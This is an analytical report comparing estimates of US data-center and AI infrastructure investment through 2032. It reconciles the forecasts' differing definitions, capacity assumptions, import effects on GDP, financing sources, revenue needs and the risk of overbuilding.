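A nowcast estimates the present or the very near future, before official figures are published. Brandsaas and colleagues built theirs from Dodge Construction Network's commercial project list, which gives a planned cost for each site. They found that those costs usually include equipment as well as the building.

The researchers based their model on three historical averages. Developers abandoned about 33 percent of projects, took about 11 months to move from plan to construction, and took longer to build more expensive projects. By the researchers' formula, a $1 billion project takes 19 months to build and a $10 billion project about 24. They ran 1,000 simulations, randomly choosing which projects developers would abandon, and added up the spending on the rest.

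Across the simulations, investment in the second quarter of 2026 averaged an annual rate of $370 billion, with 5 percent of results below about $240 billion and 5 percent above $450 billion. Most of the spread came from a few very large projects. The median plan in 2025 was worth $216 million and the average was nearly $2 billion, so a simulation that cancels one or two of the largest projects gives a much lower total. Abandonment rates have ranged from about 20 to 45 percent in individual years, and a rate of 45 percent would cut average investment by 18 percent.

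Beyond about a year, the result depends on how many new projects developers announce. The table gives average annual rates for the fourth quarter of each year.

| New plans, compared with 2024–2025 | Late 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as many | $413 billion | $357 billion |
| The same | $464 billion | $612 billion |
| Twice as many | $526 billion | $921 billion |

The project data end in September 2025. Wood Mackenzie's pipeline has grown a great deal since then, so the scenario with only a quarter as many new plans looks unlikely. However, the official data suggest that spending is running somewhat behind the nowcast. Brandsaas and colleagues estimate that buildings make up 30 percent of data-center investment. At that ratio, October's $105.2 billion of construction corresponds to about $350 billion of total investment, compared with at least $413 billion in the table for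 late 2026. The ratio is approximate because machines arrive after the buildings and the mix changes as construction speeds up.

The researchers' estimates of past investment matched the national accounts fairly well. This comparison is a better test for computers than for buildings, because the Census Bureau draws its survey sample from Dodge's list, which the researchers also used. The nowcast probably misses most replacement equipment, because a company can install new servers in an existing building without starting a construction project.

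| Measure | Latest US annual rate | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Census construction spending | $105.2 billion, October 2026 | Land, IT equipment, public projects |
| BEA computer investment | About $386 billion, Q1 2026 | Buildings, communications equipment, in-house servers |
| Brandsaas and colleagues | $413–526 billion, Q4 2026 | Actual plans after September 2025, software, most replacements |

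The first two can be added together once ordinary computers are removed. The third already includes both buildings and machines, so adding it to either of the others would count the same investment twice.

### Imported chips and GDP growth

Gross domestic product, or GDP, measures what a country produces:

*GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports*

When a US company buys a $4 million rack from a foreign factory, investment rises by $4 million. Imports also rise by $4 million, and statisticians subtract them, so GDP doesn't change. The subtraction removes a foreign product that the investment figure had already counted, and doesn't mean that the import harmed the economy.

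Most of a data center's value is in its machines, so subtracting imports greatly reduces its direct addition to GDP. Brandsaas and colleagues assume that 80 percent of the equipment is imported. On that assumption, imports would make up $22.4 billion of the $28 billion of IT equipment on Van Nieuwerburgh's 1 GW campus. The owner would invest $41 billion, but the direct addition to GDP would be $18.6 billion, or 45 percent of the investment. Brandsaas and colleagues give a figure of 44 percent for data centers in general.

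Carpinelli and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the first nine months of 2025. Server imports were almost double their value a year earlier, and most came from Mexico and Vietnam. In the first quarter, investment in information-processing equipment and software contributed more than 1 percentage point to GDP growth before imports were subtracted and almost 0.3 points after. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Over the nine months, the net contribution averaged about 20 percent of GDP growth.

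The economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025 to equipment and software in this category. His figure doesn't contradict the 20 percent, because US demand includes spending on foreign goods. It is misleading when repeated as AI's share of the growth in US production.

The same pattern held in the third quarter of 2026. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That calculation doesn't separate out the construction of data centers and power stations, so AI's net contribution was probably above zero.

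Growth figures also measure the change in investment, while a buildout total adds up its level. As an approximation:

*Contribution to GDP growth = increase in investment ÷ previous year's GDP*

In the nowcast, investment rises from an annual rate of $58 billion in late 2024 to $179 billion in late 2025. Its contribution to growth is calculated from the $121 billion increase rather than the full $179 billion, and comes to about 0.41 percentage points, or 0.18 after subtracting imports. In the scenario where new plans fall to a quarter of their recent pace, investment drops from $413 billion in late 2026 to $357 billion a year later. This decline takes 0.17 percentage points off growth before adjusting for imports, even though owners are still spending twice as much as in late 2025.

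Subtracting imports is difficult. Some imported computers go to households, so Soto and colleagues scale down the trade figures by multiplying them by capital goods' share of all capital and consumer goods traded, excluding food and cars. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that official data may also miss some American production. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made abroad, and the price of an imported rack includes payment for that design work. Unless statisticians record the payment as an American export of services, the accounts treat part of Nvidia's output as foreign.

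## The main estimates on a common basis

The forecasts are comparable only if they cover the same country, the same years and roughly the same assets. Adjusting for different years is fairly easy, but isolating US spending is harder because most of the global estimates don't include a separate figure for it.

### The American share

McKinsey expects the United States to receive more than 40 percent of global data-center spending through 2030. PwC puts the share at 48 percent. Xie and colleagues estimate that the country had 67 percent of AI-oriented capacity in 2024 and will have 73 percent in 2030.

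The first two percentages are shares of spending on all kinds of data centers, while the third is a share of gigawatts at AI sites only, which are more concentrated in the United States. PwC's figure is also an average over 25 years. The Next Web's *PwC projects that the global investment in AI infrastructure* reports that, in PwC's forecast, equipment rises from about 70 percent of spending now to 93 percent by 2050. Much of the spending behind PwC's 48 percent is therefore for new equipment in existing buildings in the 2030s and 2040s, so the figure is weak evidence about where companies will build before 2030.

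Definitions can't explain the whole gap. AI accounts for 78 percent of McKinsey's $6.7 trillion. If 73 percent of that AI spending went to the United States, American AI data centers alone would account for 57 percent of the world's data-center spending, a larger share than McKinsey's minimum or PwC's figure for all American data centers.

The 73 percent US share of AI capacity is probably too high because some sites are undisclosed. Xie and colleagues find 48.5 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2030, including only 2.5 GW in China, while McKinsey forecasts 156 GW. If the difference of about 107 GW is distributed like data centers in general, with about 43 percent in the United States, the US share falls to 52 percent.

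McKinsey's *Powering AI*, a 2026 article about electricity supply, gives a higher forecast of 121 GW of US data-center IT load by 2030, about 84 GW more than today. This increase is 61 percent of the 137 GW of worldwide growth in the firm's older forecast. Either the US share has risen or the worldwide forecast is out of date, and probably both.

A US share of 50 to 60 percent fits this evidence best, though this is a judgment. The choice matters a lot for Lee and Greenbaum's total because they give no US share. Their yearly figures add up to $6.0 trillion for 2026–2030 and $7.6 trillion for 2026–2031. If spending grows in 2032 at the same rate as in 2031, the total for 2026–2032 is $9.3 trillion.

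| US share | 2026–2030 | 2026–2031 | 2026–2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (McKinsey's minimum) | $2.4 trillion | $3.0 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| 48% (PwC) | $2.9 trillion | $3.6 trillion | $4.5 trillion |
| 50–60% | $3.0–3.6 trillion | $3.8–4.6 trillion | $4.6–5.6 trillion |
| 73% (Xie and colleagues) | $4.4 trillion | $5.6 trillion | $6.8 trillion |

### US spending through 2030 and through 2032

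The next table restates the main dollar estimates as US spending from 2025 on, in ordinary dollars. The letters mark the adjustments:

- **A:** the forecaster's own US share, or one based on its regional figures
- **B:** a US share of 50 to 60 percent
- **C:** $0.3 trillion added for 2025
- **D:** yearly spending inferred from a few published points
- **E:** inflation of 2.5 percent a year added

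| Estimate | 2025–2030 | 2025–2032 | Adjustments | Counts replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLL | Up to $1.9 trillion | | A, C | Apparently not |
| McKinsey (2025) | $2.7 trillion or more | | A | Yes |
| PwC | $2.8 trillion | $4.1 trillion | A, D, E | Yes |
| Lee and Greenbaum | $3.3–3.9 trillion | $4.9–5.9 trillion | B, C, D (2032 only) | Yes |
| Dell'Oro Group | $5.0–5.9 trillion | | B, C, D | Yes |
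| Van Nieuwerburgh, September | $6.4 trillion | $10.3 trillion | D (2030 only) | Probably not |
| October version, from EconoTimes | $6.5 trillion | Nearly $9 trillion | D (2030 only) | Probably not |

The $0.3 trillion for 2025 is a rough estimate. Official statistics suggest about $0.16 trillion, which is too low because they omit some servers. Extending PwC's forecast back a year gives $0.35 trillion, the figure used in the PwC row.

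Van Nieuwerburgh's totals through 2030 come from the rising schedule that most closely reproduces his September result. If owners pay for machines only in the year a site opens, the September figure falls to about $5.5 trillion. The September and October versions are almost equal through 2030 and differ mainly in 2031 and 2032, because on the rising schedule owners start paying for sites that open after 2032 only in 2031.

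Three cells are empty because the forecasts stop at 2030, and extending them to 2032 would mean inventing growth figures for the two years on which forecasters disagree most. Brandsaas and colleagues and Morgan Stanley have no row because their forecasts end in 2027 and 2028.

The table keeps the cost of power plants in McKinsey's estimate and Lee and Greenbaum's, the two that clearly include it. Removing it would lower each estimate by less than $0.2 trillion through 2030. The table does not add the cost of replacing machines to the estimates that omit it, because that cost depends on how long the machines last.

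The highest estimate through 2030 is still more than three times the lowest, even for one country and one set of years.

### From $2.1 trillion to $10.3 trillion

The largest gap is between McKinsey's 2025 forecast and Van Nieuwerburgh's September total. McKinsey gives no US figure for AI alone, but 40 percent of its global AI forecast comes to 50 GW and $2.1 trillion. The table starts from those figures and applies Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt to all the added capacity.

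| Step | Capacity | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, US AI capacity to 2030 | 50 GW | $2.1 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| More capacity by the end of 2030 | 57 GW | $2.3 trillion | $4.4 trillion |
| Sites that open in 2031 and 2032 | 76 GW | $3.1 trillion | $7.5 trillion |
| Rising prices and unfinished sites | | $2.8 trillion | $10.3 trillion |

Raising capacity from 50 GW to 183 GW therefore adds about $5.5 trillion, two-thirds of the total gap. The split between the second and third rows depends on when sites open. If the same number open every year, the extra capacity by 2030 costs $3.6 trillion and the last two years add $1.9 trillion.

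The calculation assumes that the US share of AI spending is the same as its share of all data-center spending. If the US share of AI spending were instead 50 to 60 percent, McKinsey's starting point would rise to 62–75 GW and $2.6–3.1 trillion. The extra capacity would then add only $4.4–4.9 trillion, and part of the apparent disagreement about capacity would be due to assuming too low a US share.

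Van Nieuwerburgh's list also includes non-AI data centers. If we start instead from McKinsey's forecast for all American data centers, about 60 GW and $2.7 trillion, the cost of the extra capacity falls to $5.0 trillion.

McKinsey probably measures capacity as IT load, whereas Van Nieuwerburgh measures it as facility power. If so, McKinsey's 50 GW corresponds to 60 GW of facility power, and the cost difference due to capacity shrinks by another $0.4 trillion.

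The first row needs no price adjustment only because two differences cancel out. Excluding the replacements and power plants that Van Nieuwerburgh leaves out lowers the cost of McKinsey's 50 GW to $1.5 trillion, and using his higher price for machines brings it back to about $2.1 trillion.

### How many gigawatts

Capacity explains most of the gap, so other capacity forecasts can help show which side is closer. *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW by 2033* (Walton, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF expects American data centers to need about 118 GW by 2030. SemiAnalysis's *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a US buildout that goes "from +21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030."

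The 84 GW is almost certainly the capacity added in 2030 alone. The same article forecasts that on-site generation will power well over half of new data centers from 2028, and that the market for that equipment will pass 50 GW a year by 2029. Those forecasts are inconsistent with a total of only 84 GW over the whole period. If annual additions grew steadily between the two points, the country would add about 235 GW in five years.

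| Forecast | Added by end of 2030 | Added by end of 2032 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 26 GW | | AI sites with public plans |
| McKinsey (2025) | 50 GW | | AI, at a 40% US share |
| JLL | 53 GW | | All data centers |
| BloombergNEF, from Walton | 56–68 GW | 110–122 GW | All data centers |
| McKinsey (2026) | 101 GW | 152 GW | All data centers |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 107–137 GW | 183 GW | Planned sites, after cancellations |
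| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | About 235 GW | | All data centers |

The table converts McKinsey's 2026 forecast from IT load to facility power at a PUE of 1.2. The 2032 figure assumes steady growth toward the sevenfold increase McKinsey expects by 2035. The BloombergNEF row subtracts existing capacity of 50 to 62 GW, the range in other sources, and assumes steady growth from 2030 to 2033. Some forecasts start in 2025 and others in 2026, but this makes little difference because so much of the capacity comes later.

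McKinsey forecast in April 2025 that about 60 GW of IT load would open in the United States, for AI and other uses together. Its newer forecast is 84 GW. Converted to facility power, the newer figure is close to the low end of Van Nieuwerburgh's range for 2030, so much of the gap between McKinsey's capacity figure and his comes from using the older forecast. McKinsey hasn't published a dollar figure for the new forecast. At $38 billion to $49 billion per gigawatt of IT load, 84 GW would cost $3.2 trillion to $4.1 trillion, compared with the $2.7 trillion implied by its older estimate.

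The article also gives 120 GW as the total new power these data centers will need. That is 1.43 times the IT load, more than cooling and other overheads would explain in a modern data center, so the figure may include grid reserves or losses. If 120 GW were treated as facility power, McKinsey's estimate would fall within Van Nieuwerburgh's range.

Judging by the table, the path of power demand to 2030 seems less certain than McKinsey describes. McKinsey calls it "relatively certain" in all its scenarios because companies have announced projects and secured places in the grid queue. But it also finds that contracted and high-confidence requests for grid power total twice the demand it forecasts, and that all requests together total nine times the forecast. A forecaster who trusted the contracts would expect about twice as much capacity as McKinsey does, which is roughly what Eliahou Ontiveros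 and colleagues expect.

### What companies are spending in 2026

With 2026 nearly over, the estimates for this year should be close together. The table converts them to US data-center spending. Where an estimate is a world total with no US share given, the table counts 50 to 60 percent of it as US spending. The hyperscaler row keeps the wider range of 50 to 73 percent used earlier.

| Source | Figure for 2026 | US data-center spending |
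|---|---|---|
| McKinsey (2025) | About 15 GW of new AI capacity, world | $200 billion, AI only, without replacements |
| Official statistics | Annual rates, early 2026 and October | $255–350 billion |
| PwC | $800 billion, world | $385 billion |
| Lee and Greenbaum | $765 billion, world | $380–460 billion |
| McKinsey (2026) | About 10 GW of new IT load, US | $380–490 billion |
| Five hyperscalers | About $800 billion, all capex | $360–525 billion |
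| Brandsaas and colleagues | Annual rates, second and fourth quarters | $370–525 billion |
| Dell'Oro Group | Over $1 trillion, world | Over $500–600 billion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | None published | $500–650 billion on the rising schedules |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | 21 GW of new capacity, US | $630–860 billion |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest. Excluding McKinsey's old forecast and the official statistics, which both miss a lot of the spending, most estimates fall between $360 billion and $650 billion, which is still a wide range given that companies have already spent most of the money.

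Some of the difference comes from timing. The last row includes the full cost of 21 GW in the year that capacity opens, although owners paid part of that cost in 2024 and 2025. But timing can't explain why McKinsey's newer forecast has only about 12 GW of facility power opening in the same year. Either one of the two figures is badly wrong about the present, or they are based on different definitions of an open data center.

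The world totals also differ before anyone applies a US share. In March 2026 Dell'Oro Group expected buyers to spend over $1 trillion and install well over 10 million high-end accelerators in 2026. Lee and Greenbaum's inputs imply only 6.1 million accelerators, because they price every one as an expensive Rubin system. Dell'Oro also counts ordinary servers and storage, which probably accounts for much of its higher spending total.

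If two forecasts assume the same growth rate but start from different levels of spending, the dollar gap between them widens every year. For example, if both assume that US spending grows by 20 percent a year through 2032, but one starts from $385 billion in 2026 and the other from $650 billion, their totals for 2026–2032 are $5.0 trillion and $8.4 trillion, a difference of $3.4 trillion.

### Which differences matter most

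The table ranks the causes of the spread by the largest amount each can account for. The amounts overlap, so they don't add up to the total spread.

| Cause | Size | How measured | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US capacity by 2030 | $3.4–7.5 trillion | 53 GW against 137 GW or 235 GW, at $41 billion each | Disagreement |
| World or US total | $4.0 trillion | McKinsey's $6.7 trillion against $2.7 trillion | Definition |
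| End year, 2030 or 2032 | $1.3–3.9 trillion | PwC at the low end, Van Nieuwerburgh at the high end | Definition |
| Size of the US share | $2.5 trillion | 40% against 73% of Lee and Greenbaum's $7.6 trillion | Disagreement |
| Sites unfinished in 2032 | Up to $2.1 trillion | Counted or left out of Van Nieuwerburgh's total | Definition |
| Cost per gigawatt | $2.0 trillion | $30 billion against $41 billion, on 183 GW | Disagreement |
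| Replacement equipment | $0.6–1.8 trillion | Six-year or four-year lives, on the rising schedule | Both |
| AI only or all data centers | $0.6 trillion | McKinsey's US totals | Definition |
| Power plants | $0.4–0.6 trillion | McKinsey's price in MUFG, on 183 GW | Definition |

Arithmetic can remove differences in definition between the estimates. As published, McKinsey's $6.7 trillion and Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion are $3.6 trillion apart. When both cover only the United States through 2030, the gap is about $3.7 trillion. The gap stays almost the same by coincidence, but McKinsey's figure falls from about two-thirds of Van Nieuwerburgh's to less than half.

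Replacement spending belongs in both groups, because whether to count it is a choice of definition, while the amount depends on how soon owners discard their machines. Estimates of cost per gigawatt differ partly over current prices, which better data on equipment purchases could settle, and partly over whether prices will keep rising. On Van Nieuwerburgh's schedule, the assumed 4 percent annual price rise adds about $1.7 trillion through 2032, nearly as much as using the high estimate of today's prices instead of the low one.

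Most of the remaining disagreement is about how many gigawatts of capacity American developers will open. At $41 billion per gigawatt, an error of 25 GW changes the total by about $1 trillion, and the forecasts for 2030 alone differ by several times 25 GW.

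## Whether the estimates are too low

The published totals leave out real costs, and forecasters tend to expect too little from AI. Either problem could make the totals too low, but the second appears mainly in dollar forecasts and much less in forecasts of how many gigawatts developers will open.

### Costs the totals leave out

McKinsey says its total "likely undercounts" the investment needed because it covers only three of the five groups that invest in computing. The total leaves out operators, which include the hyperscalers, and developers of AI models. Of its $5.2 trillion for AI, $0.8 trillion goes to builders, $1.3 trillion to suppliers of power, cooling and electrical equipment, and $3.1 trillion to makers of chips and servers.

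The undercount is probably much smaller than the phrase "three of five" suggests, even though the uncounted groups include hyperscalers, the biggest buyers. McKinsey sorts the money by who receives it, so it counts a server that Microsoft buys under the companies that make servers. The missing items are mostly software, automation and research. McKinsey also lists custom chips among them, but those chips would fill capacity that it has already priced.

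A US buildout total should include money spent on long-lived assets in the United States because of the data centers, unless the price of another item already covers it. It should exclude chip factories. Chipmakers recover the cost of a factory through the price of chips, so adding both would count the same money twice, and most of the factories are in Asia.

The estimates leave out at least part of the cost of grid upgrades. Van Nieuwerburgh allows $2 billion per gigawatt for the power supply, but Reuters' *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* (2026) points out that the usual costs per gigawatt exclude what utilities may have to spend to keep old networks reliable. Utilities spend some of that money even if the data centers never open. London Economics International (2025) warns that if a utility expands for demand that doesn't arrive, other customers would probably pay. A forecaster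 who removes a cancelled campus from the total may therefore also remove the cost of grid work that the utility has already done.

| Cost | Who leaves it out | Does it belong? | Effect on Van Nieuwerburgh's September total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement machines | Van Nieuwerburgh, probably | Yes | +$0.6–1.7 trillion |
| Power plants | Van Nieuwerburgh | Yes, if utilities or owners build them for data centers | +$0.4–0.6 trillion |
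| Wider grid upgrades | Most forecasters | Yes, the share that data centers cause | +$0.4 trillion if they double his allowance |
| Refitting buildings for new machines | Most forecasters | Yes | Unknown |
| Data-center software | McKinsey | Yes, if the owner uses it for years | Unknown |
| Chip factories | Most forecasters | No, chip prices cover them | None |
| AI research, staff, electricity | Most forecasters | No, these are not data-center assets | None |

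The replacement figure assumes that machines last six years, and the grid figure is only an illustration. Together, the three costs with dollar figures would raise the $10.3 trillion total by $1.4 trillion to $2.7 trillion, or 14 to 26 percent. Through 2030 they would add only about $0.5 trillion, or 7 to 9 percent, because machines installed in 2025 don't need replacing until 2031.

Other assumptions push Van Nieuwerburgh's total up. His price per gigawatt is at the top of the range for 2025 equipment, and he applies it even to data centers that will hold cheaper, ordinary servers. At $30 billion per gigawatt instead of $41 billion, his 183 GW would cost $2.0 trillion less, roughly what the omissions would add, so the omissions don't show that his total is too low. McKinsey's total already includes replacements, power plants and transmission lines, so correcting for omissions would raise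 it less.

### Forecasts of money have fallen short

The five hyperscalers' capex provides a simple test of how hard this spending has been to predict. The table shows what a forecaster would have expected each year if they had assumed that capex would keep growing at its average rate since 2020.

| Year | Forecast from the trend since 2020 | Actual capex | Actual above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
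| 2024 | $180 billion | $240 billion | 34% |
| 2025 | $301 billion | $416 billion | 38% |
| 2026 | $557 billion | About $800 billion (projected) | 44% |

The forecast would have been too low every year, by a growing margin. Professional forecasters have made similar errors. Assuming steady growth, Dell'Oro's August 2025 forecast implied about $680 billion of worldwide data-center spending in 2026. A few months later, the firm expected nearly $1 trillion. Business Journal Daily reported that Baron Fung, a senior research director at Dell'Oro, said the industry would reach that milestone "sooner than anticipated". The firm has since nearly doubled its forecast for 2030.

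BloombergNEF revised its forecast even faster. In July 2026 it raised its forecast of US data-center demand in 2035 to 194 GW, 83 percent more than it had expected six months earlier, according to Inside Climate News. The earlier figure must have been about 106 GW. Using a chip-based model, BloombergNEF now expects demand to pass that level by 2030.

People in the industry also expected less spending. When McKinsey published its total in 2025, IT Brew asked Wes Cummins, chief executive of the data-center developer Applied Digital, whether $7 trillion was realistic. He called it "on the high end" and doubted that companies could build fast enough or find enough power. Bank of America's 2026 forecast adds up to a higher total, about $10 trillion for 2026–2030. Four hyperscalers also underestimated their own budgets, raising their combined guidance for 2026 by about 13 percent between January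 and October.

Forecasters can revise an estimate upward and still be wrong. Dell'Oro raised its 2030 figure from $1.7 trillion to more than $3 trillion, but the new figure could turn out to be as wrong as the old one. The 2026 figures are better evidence than these revisions because companies have already spent most of that money.

### Forecasts of gigawatts have not

Forecasts of physical construction, by contrast, appear to have been too high. McKinsey's forecast of the AI capacity added worldwide in 2025 was more than twice what large sites added, though smaller sites may explain part of the gap. Developers missed or quietly changed the opening dates of more than a third of the projects due that year. As of late 2026, US spending also appears to be below the forecast from the Federal Reserve Board economists' model, which starts from planned projects.

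Spending can exceed forecasts even when construction falls behind them, because newer Nvidia systems cost more per gigawatt. Companies also pay for buildings and equipment before a site opens, so a delayed campus can still raise this year's capital spending.

This difference matters for pipeline estimates because they start from gigawatts. A forecaster who expects too many gigawatts but too low a price per gigawatt can still get the total about right. But nothing in the record suggests that Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW is too low.

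### What Todd's scoring covers

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The largest errors were about what AI can do. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

Revenue forecasts were closer. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for leading AI companies was $225 billion, which he says may be too high.

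Both comparisons are indirect evidence for a larger buildout, since neither measures capital spending. Better models attract customers, whose payments help finance data centers. But AI companies can also improve their models or raise revenue by using existing machines more efficiently.

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd erred by often choosing a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. McKinsey faced the same uncertainty when it made its forecast in April 2025, and it may have made the same mistake. Van Nieuwerburgh's total already assumes that rapid growth will continue for years, so it is unlikely to be too low for that reason.

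Todd also found that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. A project pipeline is largely a list of what companies say they will build, so it resembles those leaders' predictions more than the superforecasters'.

Even a very aggressive forecast can be too high on one measure and too low on another. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Yet Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress across the scenario's numerical predictions had run at about 65 percent of the expected pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

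### Whether investors can pay for it

The companies building data centers now need much more outside money. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five hyperscalers' combined capex to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026.

Reuters compared the cost of about 110 GW of projects worldwide with the money available over roughly five years. It calculated a cost of $6.6 trillion, using $60 billion per gigawatt, the low end of a range given by Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

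| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers' operating cash flow | $5.5 trillion |
| Hyperscalers' investment-grade bonds | $1 trillion |
| Private-credit and infrastructure funds | Nearly $0.7 trillion |
| Securities backed by data-center assets and mortgages | About $0.25 trillion |
| High-yield bonds and leveraged loans | $0.15 trillion |
| Total, as Reuters rounds it | About $7.5 trillion |

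That would be enough, but it assumes that the hyperscalers spend all their operating cash flow on data centers, leaving nothing for dividends, share buybacks or other investment, and that the funds put all their money into a single industry. If the hyperscalers kept a fifth of their cash flow and the funds committed half their money, only about $6 trillion would be available.

But the shortage depends on Huang's price. At Bernstein's $36 billion per gigawatt, the same projects cost about $4 trillion, and investors could pay for them without such extreme choices. The list also omits ordinary bank loans and sales of new shares. According to 许, Van Nieuwerburgh says banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion of about $1.4 trillion in off-balance-sheet debt used for these projects.

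The estimate that hyperscalers will raise $1 trillion from bonds in five years already looks low. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). At that pace they would raise $1.5 trillion in five years.

The $7.5 trillion that Reuters could find worldwide gives a sense of scale but is not a hard limit. McKinsey's US total is well below that. On the rising schedule, Van Nieuwerburgh's September total requires about $6 trillion in the United States alone from 2026 through 2030, or four-fifths of the worldwide figure.

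The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one market could spread to others. The bank puts the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at just over $4 trillion. That figure includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to Faisal (2026) in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, so it is not a total of loans or losses.

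Heavy borrowing at individual projects could turn a modest shortfall in cash flow into a financing problem. Meta's Hyperion project has about $27 billion of debt on assets worth about $30 billion. At that level, a 10 percent fall in a project's cash flow could wipe out the owners' equity, and a larger fall would begin to cause losses for lenders. Those lenders would then demand higher rates on the next project or refuse to finance it.

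Some lenders are already cautious. Faisal reports that CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, yielding around 18 percent. A data center that earns 10 percent can't support much new debt at that rate. CoreWeave is a riskier borrower than Microsoft or Alphabet, so weak credit is more likely to stop smaller cloud companies first. The Bank of England expects the industry's financing needs to rise again in 2027 and says AI's demand for capital may already be pushing up interest rates worldwide.

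### The revenue the data centers would need

In the October version of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the 188 GW completed by 2032 would need $3.55 trillion of revenue a year to earn a 10 percent return before any effect of borrowing. EconoTimes stresses that this is what the data centers would need once they are running normally, not a forecast of sales in 2032. The calculation assumes half the revenue remains as cash after operating costs. If only a third remains, the requirement rises to $5.38 trillion a year.

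Meta and Alphabet had combined revenue of $604 billion from all their businesses in 2025, according to figures in Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* The required revenue is almost six times that. It is also about a tenth of the average annual US GDP implied by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, although some of the revenue would come from customers abroad.

OpenAI and Anthropic's $100 billion in July 2026 is less than 3 percent of the required $3.55 trillion. Reaching that figure seven years later would take growth of about 67 percent a year. The comparison slightly understates the data centers' income, because they will also earn money from cloud customers, advertising and ordinary software. But much of that business already exists and pays for older data centers.

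Estimates for smaller buildouts are lower. Anomaly Investments, in *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, cites estimates of $650 billion a year from J.P. Morgan and $2 trillion by 2030 from Bain. Van Nieuwerburgh's model requires about $19 billion a year per gigawatt, so $650 billion would support only about 34 GW. J.P. Morgan must therefore have assumed a much smaller buildout, cheaper equipment or higher margins.

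Companies can spend for years before they know whether they will earn the revenue. Current demand is a poor guide to future revenue because computing is scarce and customers pay high prices for it. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that the shortage "cannot establish what pricing will look like after today's construction pipeline opens." EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also warned in November about delayed profits.

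Pessimists have been wrong about the hyperscalers' ability to keep paying. In November 2024 the critic Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Luu found that Meta's revenue grew by 22 percent in 2025 and by 30 percent in the first half of 2026. But its operating profit grew by only 10 percent in that half, much more slowly than its capex.

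In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (December 2025), Storm predicted that the data-center investment bubble would pop, and put planned spending for 2026–2030 at $5 trillion. A year later, spending is much higher. Bubbles can last for years, so this growth doesn't refute him, but anyone who had used his argument to forecast 2026 would have been badly wrong.

### Overbuilding in telecoms and power

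Investment can collapse even when a technology succeeds. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fiber for internet traffic that took years to arrive. Investment fell sharply after 2000, and two of the biggest builders, WorldCom and Global Crossing, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. A forecast that extended the trend in 1999 would have been roughly right for a year and then far too high. Wang and Chen (2026) similarly point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that many internet companies of that period were hugely overvalued, even though the internet did transform the economy.

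Electricity forecasters have made the same mistake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) describes how an inaccurate forecast of power demand led a public power agency in Washington State to default on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983. The bonds lost nearly 90 percent of their value almost immediately.

An overbuilt industry can still spend as much as the highest forecasts, because money wasted on empty data centers counts toward cumulative spending. Overbuilding lowers the total only if a bust comes early enough to cancel later projects, so the timing of the bust matters more than its size. A bust in 2029 could remove trillions of dollars from the totals to 2032, but one in 2033 would come too late to affect any of the estimates.

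Wang and Chen cite evidence that industries whose share prices have risen very fast are more likely to crash, though their average returns are not necessarily lower. If investment behaves the same way, spending could exceed most forecasts for several years and then drop suddenly. Van Nieuwerburgh considers this a familiar pattern. In Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*, he says that in big buildouts "we get overexcited and accrue too much debt", and many investments then fail. He adds that the investments can still be important and productive.

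### Who publishes the figures

Most of the largest estimates come from organizations that benefit if clients believe in a large buildout.

| Publisher | What it sells | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips and networking equipment | High |
| Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan | Loans, share and bond sales, investment advice | High |
| McKinsey, PwC, Bain | Advice to companies that build and invest | High |
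| JLL | Leasing, sales and management of property | High |
| Dell'Oro, SemiAnalysis, Wood Mackenzie | Market data | High, but customers also pay for accuracy |
| London Economics International | Consulting, in this case for an environmental law group | Low |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, Federal Reserve Board economists | No related product | Unclear |

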